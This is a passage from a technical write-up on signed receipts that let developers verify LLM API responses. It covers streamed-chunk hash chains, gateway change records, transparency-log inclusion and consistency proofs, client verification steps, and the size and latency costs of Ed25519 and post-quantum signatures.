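Here r is the hash of the request the client sent, and e is the hash of the request after any declared changes (e equals r if there were none). C_i is the i-th chunk in a standard JSON form, counting from 1. The formulas leave out some encoding details. After n chunks, the server signs chain_n and n, and attaches the signature to the last chunk.

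Suppose the insurance summary arrives in three chunks:

- C_1: "Water damage is covered,"
- C_2: "except for floods,"
- C_3: "up to €20,000."

The server signs chain_3 and the number 3. The client numbers the chunks in the order they arrive and does the same calculation.

| What arrives | What the client gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C_1, C_2, C_3 | chain_3 | Matches the signed value |
| C_1, C_3 (deletion) | SHA-256(chain_1 ‖ hash of C_3 as chunk 2) | Wrong value and wrong count |
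| C_2, C_1, C_3 (reordering) | A chain whose first link already differs from chain_1 | Wrong value |
| C_1, C_2 (truncation) | chain_2 | No signature, since it was on C_3 |

The deletion leaves the developer with a sentence that reads smoothly but lacks the exclusion, which is the fault in the insurance example. If the client's value matches the signed one, nothing was lost after the provider signed, so the developer can rule out the network and look at the model or the filter.

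Because the chain starts from the request, the same three chunks sent in reply to a different request produce a different final value. If the client supplies a nonce, Guan includes it in the request hash, so repeating the request with a new nonce starts a different chain.

The server can also sign the chain partway through. A checkpoint signed after chunk 200 covers the first 200 chunks, so the client can still verify them if the connection fails at chunk 250. The extra signature is probably worthwhile for a report that takes an agent ten minutes to write, but for a three-line summary it makes more sense to repeat the request.

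Flores's method joins the text from all the events and signs the result, so a gateway can merge two small events into one without invalidating the signature. In Guan's chain, merging two events changes the final value. However, the chain covers tool calls (a model's requests for other software to do something) because it hashes whole events. The two published rules for extracting text from Flores's events skip tool calls.

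Tool calls need this protection. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 services that route requests to models. The study found malicious code inserted into tool calls on their way back to the user.

A provider can combine the two methods by sending an opening receipt in the headers and using the final chain value as the response hash in the closing receipt. AEX has no field for a serving configuration, so the receipt would have to provide the log fields.

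### Responses that pass through a gateway

The insurer might reach the model through a gateway that adds an instruction to keep summaries short and removes account numbers from the answer. Either change makes a hash differ from what the developer expects, so the developer needs a way to tell these changes from tampering.

Guan has each intermediary sign a record of each change it makes. A record for a request contains the request hash before and after the change, the intermediary's name and a label for the policy it applied. The records must form an unbroken chain from the request the client sent to the request the provider says it executed. Every record must use the same nonce and cover the same parts of the request, so an intermediary can't weaken the check partway along the chain without being noticed.

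The client can choose which fields to protect, so a gateway can still add others, such as a tracking number. Guan's format also records which protected fields were absent. This prevents the gateway from secretly adding a protected field that the developer deliberately left out.

Records for responses work in a similar way. The provider signs the hash of its complete original output, and each intermediary signs a step from one hash to the next, ending at what the client received. The client can check that the steps connect without seeing the original text. However, it can't use checkpoints after a rewrite, because a checkpoint covers the beginning of the provider's stream and the client now has different text. Guan forbids combining checkpoints with rewrites.

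A complete set of records shows who changed a response, but not whether the change was reasonable. If the gateway's redaction software deleted the flood exclusion along with an account number, the records would pass verification. The developer would still see that the gateway had edited the answer, and could ask the gateway's operator for the original.

Gateways can also substitute a cheaper model. Flores describes a router that advertises model X but uses model Y. Without the provider's private key, the router can't forge a seal, so it can only pass on the genuine one, which names model Y, or drop it. If the provider has declared that it seals every response, the client will notice a missing seal. Flores therefore has clients accept a valid seal that arrives through an unregistered address and report the address alongside it. If clients rejected relayed seals, honest routers would have no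 way to prove which model they used.

The seal reveals the swap only if someone compares its model name with the one the developer requested. Even then, if the provider gives a large and a small version the same name, the seal doesn't show which one answered. A receipt that points to a configuration entry distinguishes them, because the two versions have different hashes.

Wang and Tian built a gateway that can show which route it took. The part that reads requests and contacts providers runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments in Amazon's cloud with hardware attestation. The gateway's operator handles accounts and quotas but sees only encrypted traffic. With each request, the client sends a contract that lists the routes the gateway may try first, which failures permit a fallback to another route, the maximum number of attempts and the prices. The operator has its own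 policy, and the enclave software allows only what both the contract and the policy permit.

A contract may require the gateway to try provider A first and use B only after a temporary failure at A, such as a timeout. The client then accepts an answer from B if the signed record shows A's failure first, and rejects it if the record shows only B, even though B is a permitted route. When Wang and Tian deleted the failed attempt from a record, the client rejected what remained. The gateway may switch to another provider only before it sends any of the response. If a provider fails midway, the stream ends without a signed closing record, so the client never gets a confirmed answer that combines output from two models.

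The prototype completed 30 live streaming requests, each with a closing record that the client accepted. The contract allowed only one route for each request, so the live test shows that the encryption, attestation and signing work together with a real provider, while the evidence for fallback comes from tests with simulated providers. Wang and Tian also leave the provider outside the protected part. Their record can show that the gateway requested a certain model from a provider, but only the provider's own receipt can show which configuration produced the response.

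### When several models produce one answer

A single provider may also use several models for one answer. A small router model might read the insurance claim and choose a main model, and a filter model might check the summary before the developer sees it. If the same three models handle every request, one configuration entry can describe them all, and the receipt needs no extra fields.

A router exists to make choices, though, and an entry that lists five possible main models doesn't show which one wrote the summary. The receipt then has to list the components that ran. Tsyrulnikov leaves receipts for multi-stage systems to later versions, but Schmalbach's proposed "route receipt" suggests most of the fields, including the requested and resolved models, any fallback and any safety action. With a log entry for each component, the middle of the receipt could look like this:

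```
"requested_model": "example-model-latest",
"route": [
  {"role": "router",     "entry_index": 51007, "entry_hash": "b07f...22e1",
   "result": "chose main model"},
  {"role": "main_model", "entry_index": 51020, "entry_hash": "4d9a...c836",
   "result": "completed"},
  {"role": "filter",     "entry_index": 50988, "entry_hash": "e15c...7f04",
   "result": "removed text"}
],
"fallback":   "none",
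"redactions": []
```

Here the developer would look at the filter first. The requested name also matters, because the model behind a "latest" name changes. Schmalbach describes a hypothetical case in which a legal software company tests its product in March under such a name. By April the name points to a newer model, which drops an exception from a contract summary. A receipt that lists both the requested name and the name of the model that responded shows the cause immediately.

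The receipt should list failed attempts. Otherwise, a fallback can look like the first choice, as in Wang and Tian's test. Schmalbach also wants receipts to state what didn't happen. Recording "none" for fallback rules it out as an explanation, whereas a missing field could mean that nobody checked. If the provider withholds a detail, such as the exact safety rule that the filter applied, the receipt should mark the field as redacted and give a reason.

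Each component should sign its own part of the list, including hashes of its input and output. If the last server filled in the whole list, it would be copying labels from the others, with the same risk of drift as the settings file. The last server can check the other signatures and then sign the complete list. For an agent that calls models dozens of times, the list would be very long. Rotzin's approach looks more practical in that case because it makes each receipt a leaf in a Merkle tree, so one root hash covers the whole session.

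For a streamed answer, the server should wait for the main model's first word before it sends the headers. By then the router has chosen a model and any permitted fallback has happened, so the opening receipt can identify the router and the model generating the answer. The filter's result can only go in the closing receipt.

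## Checking a receipt on the client

When the summary arrives, the insurance developer's software still has the request it sent and the nonce it chose. It also holds a public key for the log operator and knows which provider it meant to call. With these it can check the receipt in eight steps:

1. Find the provider's public key without relying on the receipt.
2. Verify the receipt's signature.
3. Compare the nonce with the one it sent, and the time with its own clock.
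4. Hash the request it sent and the response it received, and compare both hashes with the receipt.
5. Get the log operator's signed tree head and compare it with the tree size and root hash in the receipt.
6. Check the inclusion proof for the configuration entry.
7. Check that the log has only grown since the last tree head it saved.
8. Decide whether to accept this configuration.

Each step relies on the ones before it. A valid signature is useful only if the key belongs to the right company, and a matching nonce is useful only if the signature is valid. The log checks come later because they may need a download, which would be wasted on a forged receipt. The user's rules come last, as they do in Tsyrulnikov's format, because they should apply only to a configuration that is in the log.

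For a streamed response, the client checks the opening receipt in this way, except for the response hash, which it checks with the closing receipt. It must also verify the closing receipt's signature.

### Starting from the right key

Suppose the developer calls provider.example through a reseller, and the reseller quietly sends the claim to a cheaper model at other.example. other.example also signs its responses, and the reseller passes on the genuine receipt. If the client reads the provider's name from the receipt and looks up that provider's key, the signature will verify. As Flores puts it, a signed object that selects its own authority "proves only self-consistency". The client therefore has to take the provider's name from its own settings. If a gateway may choose among several providers, the settings have to list them all.

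Email signatures name their own signer. This works because the receiving server later compares that name with an identity it obtained separately, but a receipt has no such step.

Providers sometimes replace their keys, so the client also needs to look up the current ones. In Flores's design, the client reads a record under the provider's domain in DNS, the public directory that translates domain names into server addresses. The record contains a hash of the provider's keys and the location of the provider's entry in the register. A thief with the register operator's signing key could publish a false entry, but the keys in it wouldn't match the hash. To forge the hash too, the thief would also need control of the provider's domain.

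The provider can safely send the authorization for a server's short-lived key along with the response, because the client checks the authorization with the long-lived key it already has. The client then confirms that the authorization is in date and names the same configuration entry as the receipt.

Tsyrulnikov requires the client to verify a receipt's signature before decoding any of its fields. Until then, the client treats the fields as an opaque string of bytes and rejects any receipt over 64 kilobytes. This probably matters most for software bugs, because a malformed receipt could crash or exploit the decoding code before the client checks the signature. Flores has the client check the seal's date before its signature. Rejecting a receipt early does little harm, but Tsyrulnikov's rule seems worth the small effort. To follow it, the provider would have to send the ten fields of the earlier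 JSON receipt as one encoded string, with the signature beside it.

Both drafts also require strict signature checking, because some software accepts malformed signatures that other software rejects. Without this requirement, the developer could rely on a receipt for two years and then find that a court's expert uses a program that rejects it.

### Matching the receipt to the exchange

The nonce must match exactly, and Flores treats any other value, including an empty one, as a failure. A client that repeats a request after a timeout needs a new nonce. Otherwise, it couldn't tell a late answer to the first attempt from an answer to the second.

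Flores recommends that the client reject a seal dated more than five minutes before or after the response arrived. Because the check uses the arrival time instead of the current time, a saved receipt still passes years later if the client recorded the arrival time. For a closing receipt, the client uses the time the last byte arrived. Otherwise, a valid receipt for a report that took ten minutes to generate would fail.

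The request hash is easy to get wrong. Many client libraries accept a request as fields and turn it into text just before sending it. If the application hashes its own copy, one extra space in that copy will look like tampering. The code that writes the bytes to the network should compute the hash and keep it until the response arrives. Many environments decompress the response before the application receives it, so Flores also defines the response content after decompression.

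### Checking the log entry by hand

Before the client relies on the root hash in a receipt, it must verify the log operator's signature over the receipt's log name, tree size and root hash. Otherwise, the provider could build its own small tree, put any configuration in it and supply a valid proof.

To see how the inclusion proof works, suppose the log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the receipt points to entry 5.

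```
                   root
              /            \
          0-3                4-7
         /    \            /     \
      0-1     2-3       4-5      6-7
      / \     / \       / \      / \
     0   1   2   3     4   5    6   7
```

Laurie and colleagues give two hashing rules in RFC 9162, the document that defines version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency:

```
leaf hash     = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
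interior hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

The proof for entry 5 contains three hashes: the leaf hash of entry 4, the node over entries 6 and 7, and the node over entries 0 to 3. The client starts with entry 5 and works upwards:

```
h[5]   = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
h[4-5] = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[4]   ‖ h[5])
h[4-7] = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[4-5] ‖ h[6-7])
root   = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[0-3] ‖ h[4-7])
```

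If the last line equals the root hash that the log operator signed, entry 5 is in the tree. To fake a proof for an unlogged configuration, the provider would have to break SHA-256 to find hashes that lead from that configuration to the signed root.

The client uses the entry's number to decide on which side to put each hash from the proof. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading the bits from right to left, the client puts the proof's hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0, so the order here is left, right, left. Trees whose size isn't a power of two have gaps along their right edge, and the full algorithm handles these by also tracking the position of the last entry. The client must reject an entry number too large for the tree, as well as a proof with too many or too few hashes.

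It makes sense to define the receipt's entry hash as the leaf hash, because the client can then start from the receipt and needs the manifest only to apply the user's rules. The developer's receipt points to entry 48,213 in a tree of 48,230 entries, so its proof contains 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

### Checking that the log only grew

The client can't tell from an inclusion proof for entry 5 whether the log operator has rewritten entry 2. To detect a rewrite, the client compares the new tree head with the one it saved earlier.

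Suppose it saved a tree head when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The consistency proof contains h[4-5], h[6-7] and h[0-3], from which the client computes both roots:

```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[0-3] ‖ h[4-5])

h[4-7]   = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[4-5] ‖ h[6-7])
new root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h[0-3] ‖ h[4-7])
```

The old root must match the saved tree head, and the new root must match the new tree head. The nodes h[0-3] and h[4-5] cover all six old entries, and the client uses the same values for them in both calculations. If the operator had changed entry 2, h[0-3] would be different in the new tree, and no single value for it could produce both roots.

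A consistency proof for a log of 48,230 entries needs at most 17 hashes. Laurie and colleagues define a single request that returns both the inclusion and consistency proofs, but sending it directly to the log can reveal which configuration a client is using.

Receipts won't always cite tree heads in order. During a gradual rollout, one server may cite a tree of 48,230 entries a minute after another cited one of 48,236. The client should compare the sizes, request a proof that the larger tree extends the smaller one, and keep the larger tree's head. If the sizes are equal, the roots must be equal too. A new client has no saved tree head, but its publisher can include a recent one in the software.

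If two tree heads with valid signatures from the log operator can't be reconciled, the client should save both, because together they are evidence against the operator. Even if a client sees a consistent history, the operator could be showing other clients a different one, which is called a split view. Clients can discover this only by comparing tree heads with each other.

### Choosing which configurations to accept

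The user makes the remaining decision. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected hardware, already offers a similar choice in its command-line tool. Users can specify whether to trust any current release from a given code repository, only the release with a certain version number, or only the release with an exact hash. Even the loosest setting requires a signed freshness statement that is at most seven days old by default, so a release should stop being accepted about a week after its last statement. Tinfoil labels these features as beta.

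Accepting only one exact configuration entry would be too strict for most users. If the provider tightened its output filter overnight, the insurer's software would stop working the next morning. With a published manifest, the developer can set a rule for each line. The software might block new weights until someone has tested them, but respond to a new filter or system prompt by rerunning a set of test claims. That would have given the developer a good chance of finding the missing exclusion before a customer did. These rules also work for secret prompts, because the manifest contains their salted hashes.

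### Reusing earlier results

Most of these checks give the same result for every response served under one configuration. After the first response, the client can save the provider's keys, the key authorization, the signed tree head, the result of the inclusion check and its decision about the configuration. If the five log fields in the next receipt match the saved ones, the client doesn't need to contact the log. It only has to verify one signature, hash the request and response, and compare the nonce and time.

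When a receipt cites a new tree head for an entry the client has already verified, the client needs only a consistency proof. The proof shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, so the entry is in the new tree too. The provider can spare clients repeated proofs by having its servers cite the same tree head all day. If the log gained 1,000 entries a day and servers always cited the latest tree head, a busy client would have to fetch a new proof about every 90 seconds.

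Keys expire, although an entry's presence in a particular tree is permanent. Flores recommends that a client's copy of the register expire after an hour. A client that can't get a new copy must then treat responses as unattributed, meaning that it hasn't confirmed where they came from. Otherwise, someone with a stolen key could keep using it by blocking the client's updates. Under this rule, any register outage longer than an hour stops verification everywhere, so Flores advises clients to refresh well before the deadline.

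Clients also need to limit how often they look up keys. Guan warns that an attacker could make a client download the provider's key list over and over by sending responses that name invented keys.

Flores advises saving the result of the check and the copy of the register it used for any response that might be disputed. If the provider later reports the key as stolen, the developer can still show what the register contained on the day of the check.

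### When someone removes the receipt

An intermediary can delete a receipt even if it can't forge one. The response then looks like it came from a provider that has never issued receipts, and if the client accepts responses without receipts, the deletion bypasses every check above.

Flores borrows a remedy from email, where a domain can publish how receivers should treat mail that lacks a valid signature. Each provider declares a policy of "all" or "none". A provider that declares "all" commits to sealing every response, so the client must refuse to attribute an unsealed response to that provider. If the policy is "none", the client draws no conclusion from a missing seal.

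The policy helps only if the client can learn it, and an attacker who can delete a header can often interfere with DNS too. Flores therefore has providers publish the policy in both DNS and the register. If the two disagree, "all" applies, and if the DNS lookup fails, the client uses the register. Clients should also remember each provider's policy and treat a switch from "all" to "none" as suspicious. An attacker can still make verification fail or cause false alarms, but can't make an unsigned response pass as a signed one. A provider with a configuration log could also log its policy, so that everyone would see when it withdrew the commitment.

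Guan lets the client mark a signature as required in its request, and a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. An intermediary could delete that mark in transit, so the client has to record that it required a signature and reject an unsigned answer itself.

A provider that sets its policy to "all" promises that every server in every region will sign, including those running fallback models. If a server doesn't sign, clients will reject its genuine responses, so most providers would probably start with "none". Until they switch, clients can't detect when a seal has been removed. Flores accepts this and has clients report a missing seal under "none" rather than treat it as an error, so that developers can install the checking software before any provider signs.

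### Telling failures apart

A client that labels every failure "invalid" will confuse a lost connection with an attack. Flores insists on a separate result for a stream that began with a valid seal and ended without one. Otherwise users might read that their provider is an impostor when the response merely stopped early. Guan recommends eight states, including several for streams that break off. For receipts that point to a log, six are probably enough:

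| State | What the client found | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every check passed | Use the response |
| Incomplete | The opening receipt is valid, but the closing receipt never came | Mark the text as partial and repeat the request |
| Missing | The response has no receipt | Block it if the provider promises receipts, otherwise record it |
| Mismatched | The receipt is valid, but the request hash or the configuration isn't the expected one | Warn, or apply the user's rule |
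| Tampered | The signature, nonce, response hash or log proof is wrong | Block it and save everything |
| Key unavailable | The client couldn't get a current key or tree head | Try again, then block it or check later |

A "tampered" result doesn't show what went wrong. An attacker may have changed the response, the provider may have cited a log entry that doesn't exist, or the client may have hashed the wrong bytes. Users can also easily misread "verified" as a guarantee that the answer is accurate, so Flores asks developers to word the result as attribution, for example "signed by provider.example".

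Whether the software should wait for the checks depends on how and when the response will be used. If an insurance employee will read the summary that afternoon, the software can check the signature and hashes immediately and check the log at lunchtime. Laurie and colleagues similarly designed their log checks to run later so that a network fault or a firewall wouldn't delay the user. If the software pays or refuses claims automatically, it should finish every check first.

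When the server streams a response, the user has read most of the text before the closing receipt arrives. The client can mark the text as unreliable afterwards, but it can't undo an action. An agent should therefore hold back tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, until it has verified the closing receipt or a signed checkpoint that covers them.

Sachde notes in a personal blog post that web browsers don't check every signed certificate timestamp for inclusion in its log. They rely on log operators to keep their promise to log each certificate, and require two timestamps as a safeguard. An AI client can reasonably do more, because it encounters new configurations far less often than a browser encounters new certificates.

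### Clients that already check a log

At least two deployed AI systems have the client check a public log before it sends a request.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Each server supplies a hardware attestation with measurements (hashes) of its software. The user's device compares these with the releases in a public append-only log, and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so a device may rely on software that no outsider has examined yet. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would extend to Google's data centres and Nvidia chips. The full set of protections was to arrive gradually over a summer preview.

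Tinfoil makes a similar check on every connection. Its client library fetches the expected measurements from Sigstore's log, gets an attestation from the server and compares the two. If they differ, the library reports an error and refuses to connect. The library may download this material through Tinfoil's own caching servers, but users don't have to trust those servers because Sigstore and the chip makers sign the material. For the same reason, an AI provider can deliver inclusion proofs itself.

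The client verifies only the first server it reaches, a router, and the router verifies the servers that run the models. Tinfoil builds the list of trusted code for each model into the router's software, so changing the list requires a new logged release. If a user lets the router choose the model, the log check identifies the software that made the choice but not the model it chose. The components list in a receipt would identify the model. Apple's servers also verify one another, according to a copy of its security guide's contents list published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents.

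| | Apple | Tinfoil | Receipt client |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before sending the request | Before sending the request | When the receipt arrives |
| What the log contains | Software measurements | Software measurements | Configuration entries |
| Evidence from the server | Hardware attestation | Hardware attestation | Provider's signature |
| After a mismatch | The server can't read the request | The library refuses to connect | The user's rules decide |

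Apple and Tinfoil check the server before sending a request because they promise privacy, and nobody can take back a request once the wrong server has read it. The insurance developer mainly needs evidence about answers, which can come after the request is sent. For sensitive claims, a receipt client could copy part of the Apple and Tinfoil method by fetching the provider's current configuration entry and applying the developer's rules to it before sending anything, then confirming that the opening receipt points to the same entry.

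Google gave outside review a larger role when it launched its comparable service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Google said an external auditor had validated the design, and it planned deeper independent verification. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent more than 80 person-days reviewing the system, including the cryptography of its transparency log. Reviewers with that much time can find flaws that no automatic check would catch. However, their report covers the system as it was during the review, whereas an iPhone checks the servers again for each request.

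### Who runs the checks

The client library, or SDK, is the natural place to check receipts because it builds the request, receives the exact bytes of the response and can add a nonce without any change to the developer's program.

A local proxy can do the same for programs that have no suitable library. Tinfoil publishes one that verifies the server at startup, stores its certificate and forwards requests from any program on the computer. The insurer could run a similar proxy for receipts, so that all its software uses the same rules and saved results. It should run the proxy itself, because a gateway company that checked its own traffic could hide any changes it made.

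Checking is harder on chat websites. Tinfoil's *Verification Types*, an older page, explains that code on a web page can't inspect the encrypted connection, so the company's chat site had to rely on auditors checking afterwards. By December 2025, Tinfoil (2025) had moved the whole check into the browser, with a panel that shows users the result. Receipts avoid the original problem because the signature covers the response, so the page doesn't need to inspect the connection. But the website sends its code again each time a user opens it, so a dishonest provider could send one user a page that always shows a green tick. A browser extension from a different publisher would prevent this, though its users would have to let that publisher's software read their chats. A phone app is somewhat better than a web page because researchers can keep and compare copies of each version.

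The same weakness affects any checker that the provider writes. A provider willing to sign false receipts could also release an SDK that skips the consistency check. Apple is in this position too, because it writes the software on its devices and approves the software they trust on the servers. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced that Apple was releasing, under a limited licence, the source code for the program that enforces the log check on users' devices, along with tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency. Outside scrutiny makes cheating riskier, but users still have to trust that their devices run the published code.

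Receipts leave more room for independent checkers, because anyone with the provider's and log operator's public keys can write a checker. Flores has published an open-source client for seals, with a mock provider for testing. Tsyrulnikov supplies 19 sample receipts, and a correct checker must reject 17 of them for faults such as a wrong key, an old date or a malformed signature. With similar samples for configuration receipts, the insurance developer could test the provider's SDK in an afternoon. An SDK could pass the tests and still fail to check receipts correctly later, so it would be sensible to recheck the day's saved receipts each night with a program from someone other than the provider.

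## Measuring size and delay

The receipt that came with the insurance summary takes up about 650 bytes as JSON with every hash at full length. Much of that goes on field names, punctuation and hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each byte. A binary format in which the version fixes the order of the fields needs only the values:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Version | 1 |
| Log identifier (a hash of the log's name) | 32 |
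| Entry hash | 32 |
| Entry index | 8 |
| Tree size | 8 |
| Root hash | 32 |
| Time | 8 |
| Nonce | 16 |
| Request hash | 32 |
| Response hash | 32 |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 |
| Total | 265 |

Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme with 32-byte public keys. HTTP headers carry text, so the server would send the receipt in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. The encoded receipt would be 356 characters long.

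A client that has saved nothing yet also needs the log operator's signature on the tree head, which adds 64 bytes, and an inclusion proof, which adds 32 bytes for each level of the tree. The proof takes at most 448 bytes for a log with 10,000 entries and 640 bytes for one with a million. The authorization for the server's key adds 145 bytes in the same binary style. With the 10,000-entry log, the total is 922 bytes for the first response and 265 bytes for each later response under the same configuration and tree head.

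A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is about 119 bytes. Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt is larger, since the required hardware measurements alone take 144 bytes. Tsyrulnikov puts typical receipts at under a kilobyte.

API responses have no typical length, but a 300-word summary is about 1,800 bytes of text. Streaming makes it larger because each event wraps a few characters in JSON that repeats the response's ID and model name. If the provider sends 400 events with 200 bytes of wrapping each, the stream is about 82 kilobytes, and the opening and closing receipts add 668 characters, or 0.8%. For a request that returns only "approve" or "refer", the receipt would be much longer than the answer, but still small compared with most claims the software sends. Compression shrinks the repetitive wrapping but barely shrinks hashes and signatures, which look random.

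### Ten times larger with post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Replacement schemes that resist this attack have much larger signatures. ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller schemes standardized by the US standards institute NIST, uses 2,420 bytes per signature and 1,312 per public key.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
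| Receipt | 265 | 2,621 |
| Log operator's signature on the tree head | 64 | 2,420 |
| Inclusion proof, 10,000 entries | 448 | 448 |
| Key authorization | 145 | 3,781 |
| Total for the first response | 922 | 9,270 |

Websites face the same problem. Let's Encrypt (2026), a free certificate authority, says that simply replacing today's certificate signatures would increase the size of the opening exchange of a secure connection to well over 10 kilobytes, slowing connections and causing some to fail.

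Receipts may need post-quantum signatures more than websites do. Let's Encrypt's post-quantum plan explains that an attacker has to forge a website's signature while the connection is being set up, so websites are at risk only once a capable quantum computer exists. But the insurance developer might produce a receipt in court eight years after the response. If such a computer existed by then, its owner could forge a receipt dated 2026, and the provider could plausibly disown a genuine one. US draft guidance would deprecate P-256, an elliptic-curve scheme with the same weakness as Ed25519, after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for nearly a fifth of all websites, has moved its own upgrade deadline from 2029 to the end of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

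For a streamed response, the provider could sign the opening receipt with Ed25519 and the closing one with ML-DSA-44. The pair would take 2,854 bytes, compared with 5,210 if both used ML-DSA-44. Because the closing receipt repeats the opening receipt's fields, the opening receipt only has to resist forgery until the closing one arrives, usually within minutes. This works as long as nobody can break Ed25519 that quickly. Signing the closing receipt with both schemes would add 64 bytes and protect it if someone found a flaw in ML-DSA.

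Falcon-512, another scheme that NIST selected, has 666-byte signatures and would reduce the receipt to 867 bytes. Falcon-512 is harder to implement safely, partly because signing normally relies on floating-point arithmetic. The first version of Tsyrulnikov's format accepts only Ed25519, so it allows neither scheme.

The way a client gets the provider's key needs protection too. In Flores's design, the client starts with a DNS lookup, and the signatures on DNS records are also getting larger. Cloudflare announced in *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC* (2026) that its public DNS service can check ML-DSA-44 signatures.

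### How Merkle Tree Certificates leave signatures out

Under Certificate Transparency, a website that sends one certificate and two SCTs would need 7,260 bytes for their three signatures with ML-DSA-44. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has the certificate authority add each certificate's details to its own log, then sign the state of that log. Independent cosigners check that the log has only grown and add their signatures. One round of signing covers every certificate added since the last round.

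A website can get two versions of the resulting certificate. The standalone version contains an inclusion proof and the signatures, so it works for any client that trusts the signers. The other version has no signatures and relies on landmarks, which are log states that the authority picks at regular intervals, such as every hour. Browsers receive the hashes for these landmarks in the background, after they or their update service has checked the signatures. During a connection, the website then only has to prove that its certificate is under one of those hashes.

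Benjamin and colleagues estimate proof and storage sizes for a certificate authority issuing 4.4 million certificates an hour. With a new log state every two seconds, a standalone certificate needs a 384-byte proof plus its signatures. With hourly landmarks, a certificate needs a 736-byte proof but no signatures. If certificates last seven days, the browser has to store at most 338 hashes for that authority, or 10,816 bytes.

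Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* reports a test of landmarks by Cloudflare and Chrome on real traffic, covering 1,000 domains and half the users of recent Chrome beta versions. Secure connections took a median of 105 milliseconds with landmarks and 116 with conventional certificates. Most browsers received new landmarks within 23 hours. The comparison used today's small signatures, so the gap should widen when conventional certificate chains use larger post-quantum ones.

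A first response under ML-DSA-44 involves three large signatures: the log operator's on the tree head, the provider's on the key authorization, and the server's on the receipt. The log operator's signature can easily be left out of the response if the client downloads a signed tree head in the background. The provider then sends only an inclusion proof that leads to that tree head. One recent tree head is enough because a configuration log grows slowly and its entries don't expire, whereas a browser needs hundreds of hashes.

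The client could include the size of its saved tree in each request, so the provider knows which proof to send. If clients updated as quickly as Chrome did, a provider could log a new output filter a day before deploying it and expect most clients to have a tree head that covers the filter. For the other clients, and for emergency changes, the provider would send the newer tree head with its signature, much as a website falls back to a standalone certificate.

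The provider can also log its key authorizations, and an inclusion proof would then replace the signature on each one. For this to work safely, the provider must sign the state of a log containing only its own entries, as the certificate authority does. Otherwise a dishonest log operator could authorize a key of its own. With both changes, the first response would need 4,878 bytes instead of 9,270.

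The signature on the receipt can't be removed in the same way, because a tree head the client already holds can't cover a response the model hasn't written yet. The provider could build a tree from each hour's receipts and sign the root afterwards. At a billion responses a day, each tree would hold about 42 million receipts, and each proof would contain 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. But the client would have to wait up to an hour and then ask for the proof, so it would be useless for deciding whether to pay a claim now.

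Signing an hourly root would work better as a supplement to signing each receipt. The server could sign each receipt with Ed25519 immediately, and the provider could sign the hourly root with ML-DSA-44. The developer would fetch the extra proof only for receipts worth keeping, and one copy of the signed root for each hour. Quantum computers weaken hash functions but don't break them, so this should preserve the evidence. It takes 1,097 bytes per archived receipt, plus the shared root.

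As of December 2026, Merkle Tree Certificates are still an Internet-Draft, but Google (2026) is developing them for Chrome and has no immediate plan to accept conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures there. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has also committed to them, with rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity. Three ML-DSA-44 cosignatures on a configuration log's tree head would again take 7,260 bytes, which is another reason to keep them out of individual responses.

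Let's Encrypt planned a test service for late 2026 and production in 2027, and in November it announced more than €1 million in funding for the work. Cloudflare's production launch is scheduled for the first quarter of 2027, according to *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026). An AI provider that wants post-quantum receipts would probably benefit from waiting for these projects' software, since much of the tree and cosigning code should be reusable.

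### Where the delay comes from

A receipt can add delay when the server signs it, before the first token, at the end of the stream, and when the client checks it.

Signing is fast. *Batched Signatures* (Joseph, Connolly and Aguilar-Melchor, 2023) reports that signatures and key exchange take from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of processor cycles. Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44 are both near the bottom of that range. Working figures for a modern server are 100,000 cycles for an Ed25519 signature and 400,000 for an ML-DSA-44 signature, or about 33 and 133 microseconds on a 3 GHz core. ML-DSA's time varies between signatures because the algorithm discards some attempts and tries again.

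The server also has to hash the request. At an assumed 500 megabytes a second, hashing a one-megabyte policy document takes two milliseconds. The server can do this while the model processes the document, and if only one model could serve the request, it can sign the opening receipt then too. If a router or fallback might change the model, the server has to wait until the choice is final before signing, but even then signing delays the first token by well under a millisecond.

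The size of the opening receipt is more likely to cause trouble. Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, found that larger certificate chains delay the first byte in steps. A server can send only a limited amount of data, usually about 14 kilobytes on a new connection, before it has to wait for the client to acknowledge it. Anything beyond that limit needs another network round trip. An opening receipt fits easily within the limit under either signature scheme, but the complete 9,270-byte set becomes 12,360 characters in base64, which leaves little room for anything else.

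Server software can impose a smaller limit on header size. By default, for example, the web server nginx sets aside one memory page, often 4 kilobytes, for the headers of a response it relays. An opening receipt signed with ML-DSA-44 takes 3,452 characters, so adding a few ordinary headers could exceed that limit and make the whole response fail. The same receipt signed with Ed25519 takes 312 characters.

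If the server hashes the text while streaming it, then at the end of the stream it only has to finish the hash, sign the closing receipt and send it, which should take a fraction of a millisecond. The delay affects only software that waits for the closing receipt before acting.

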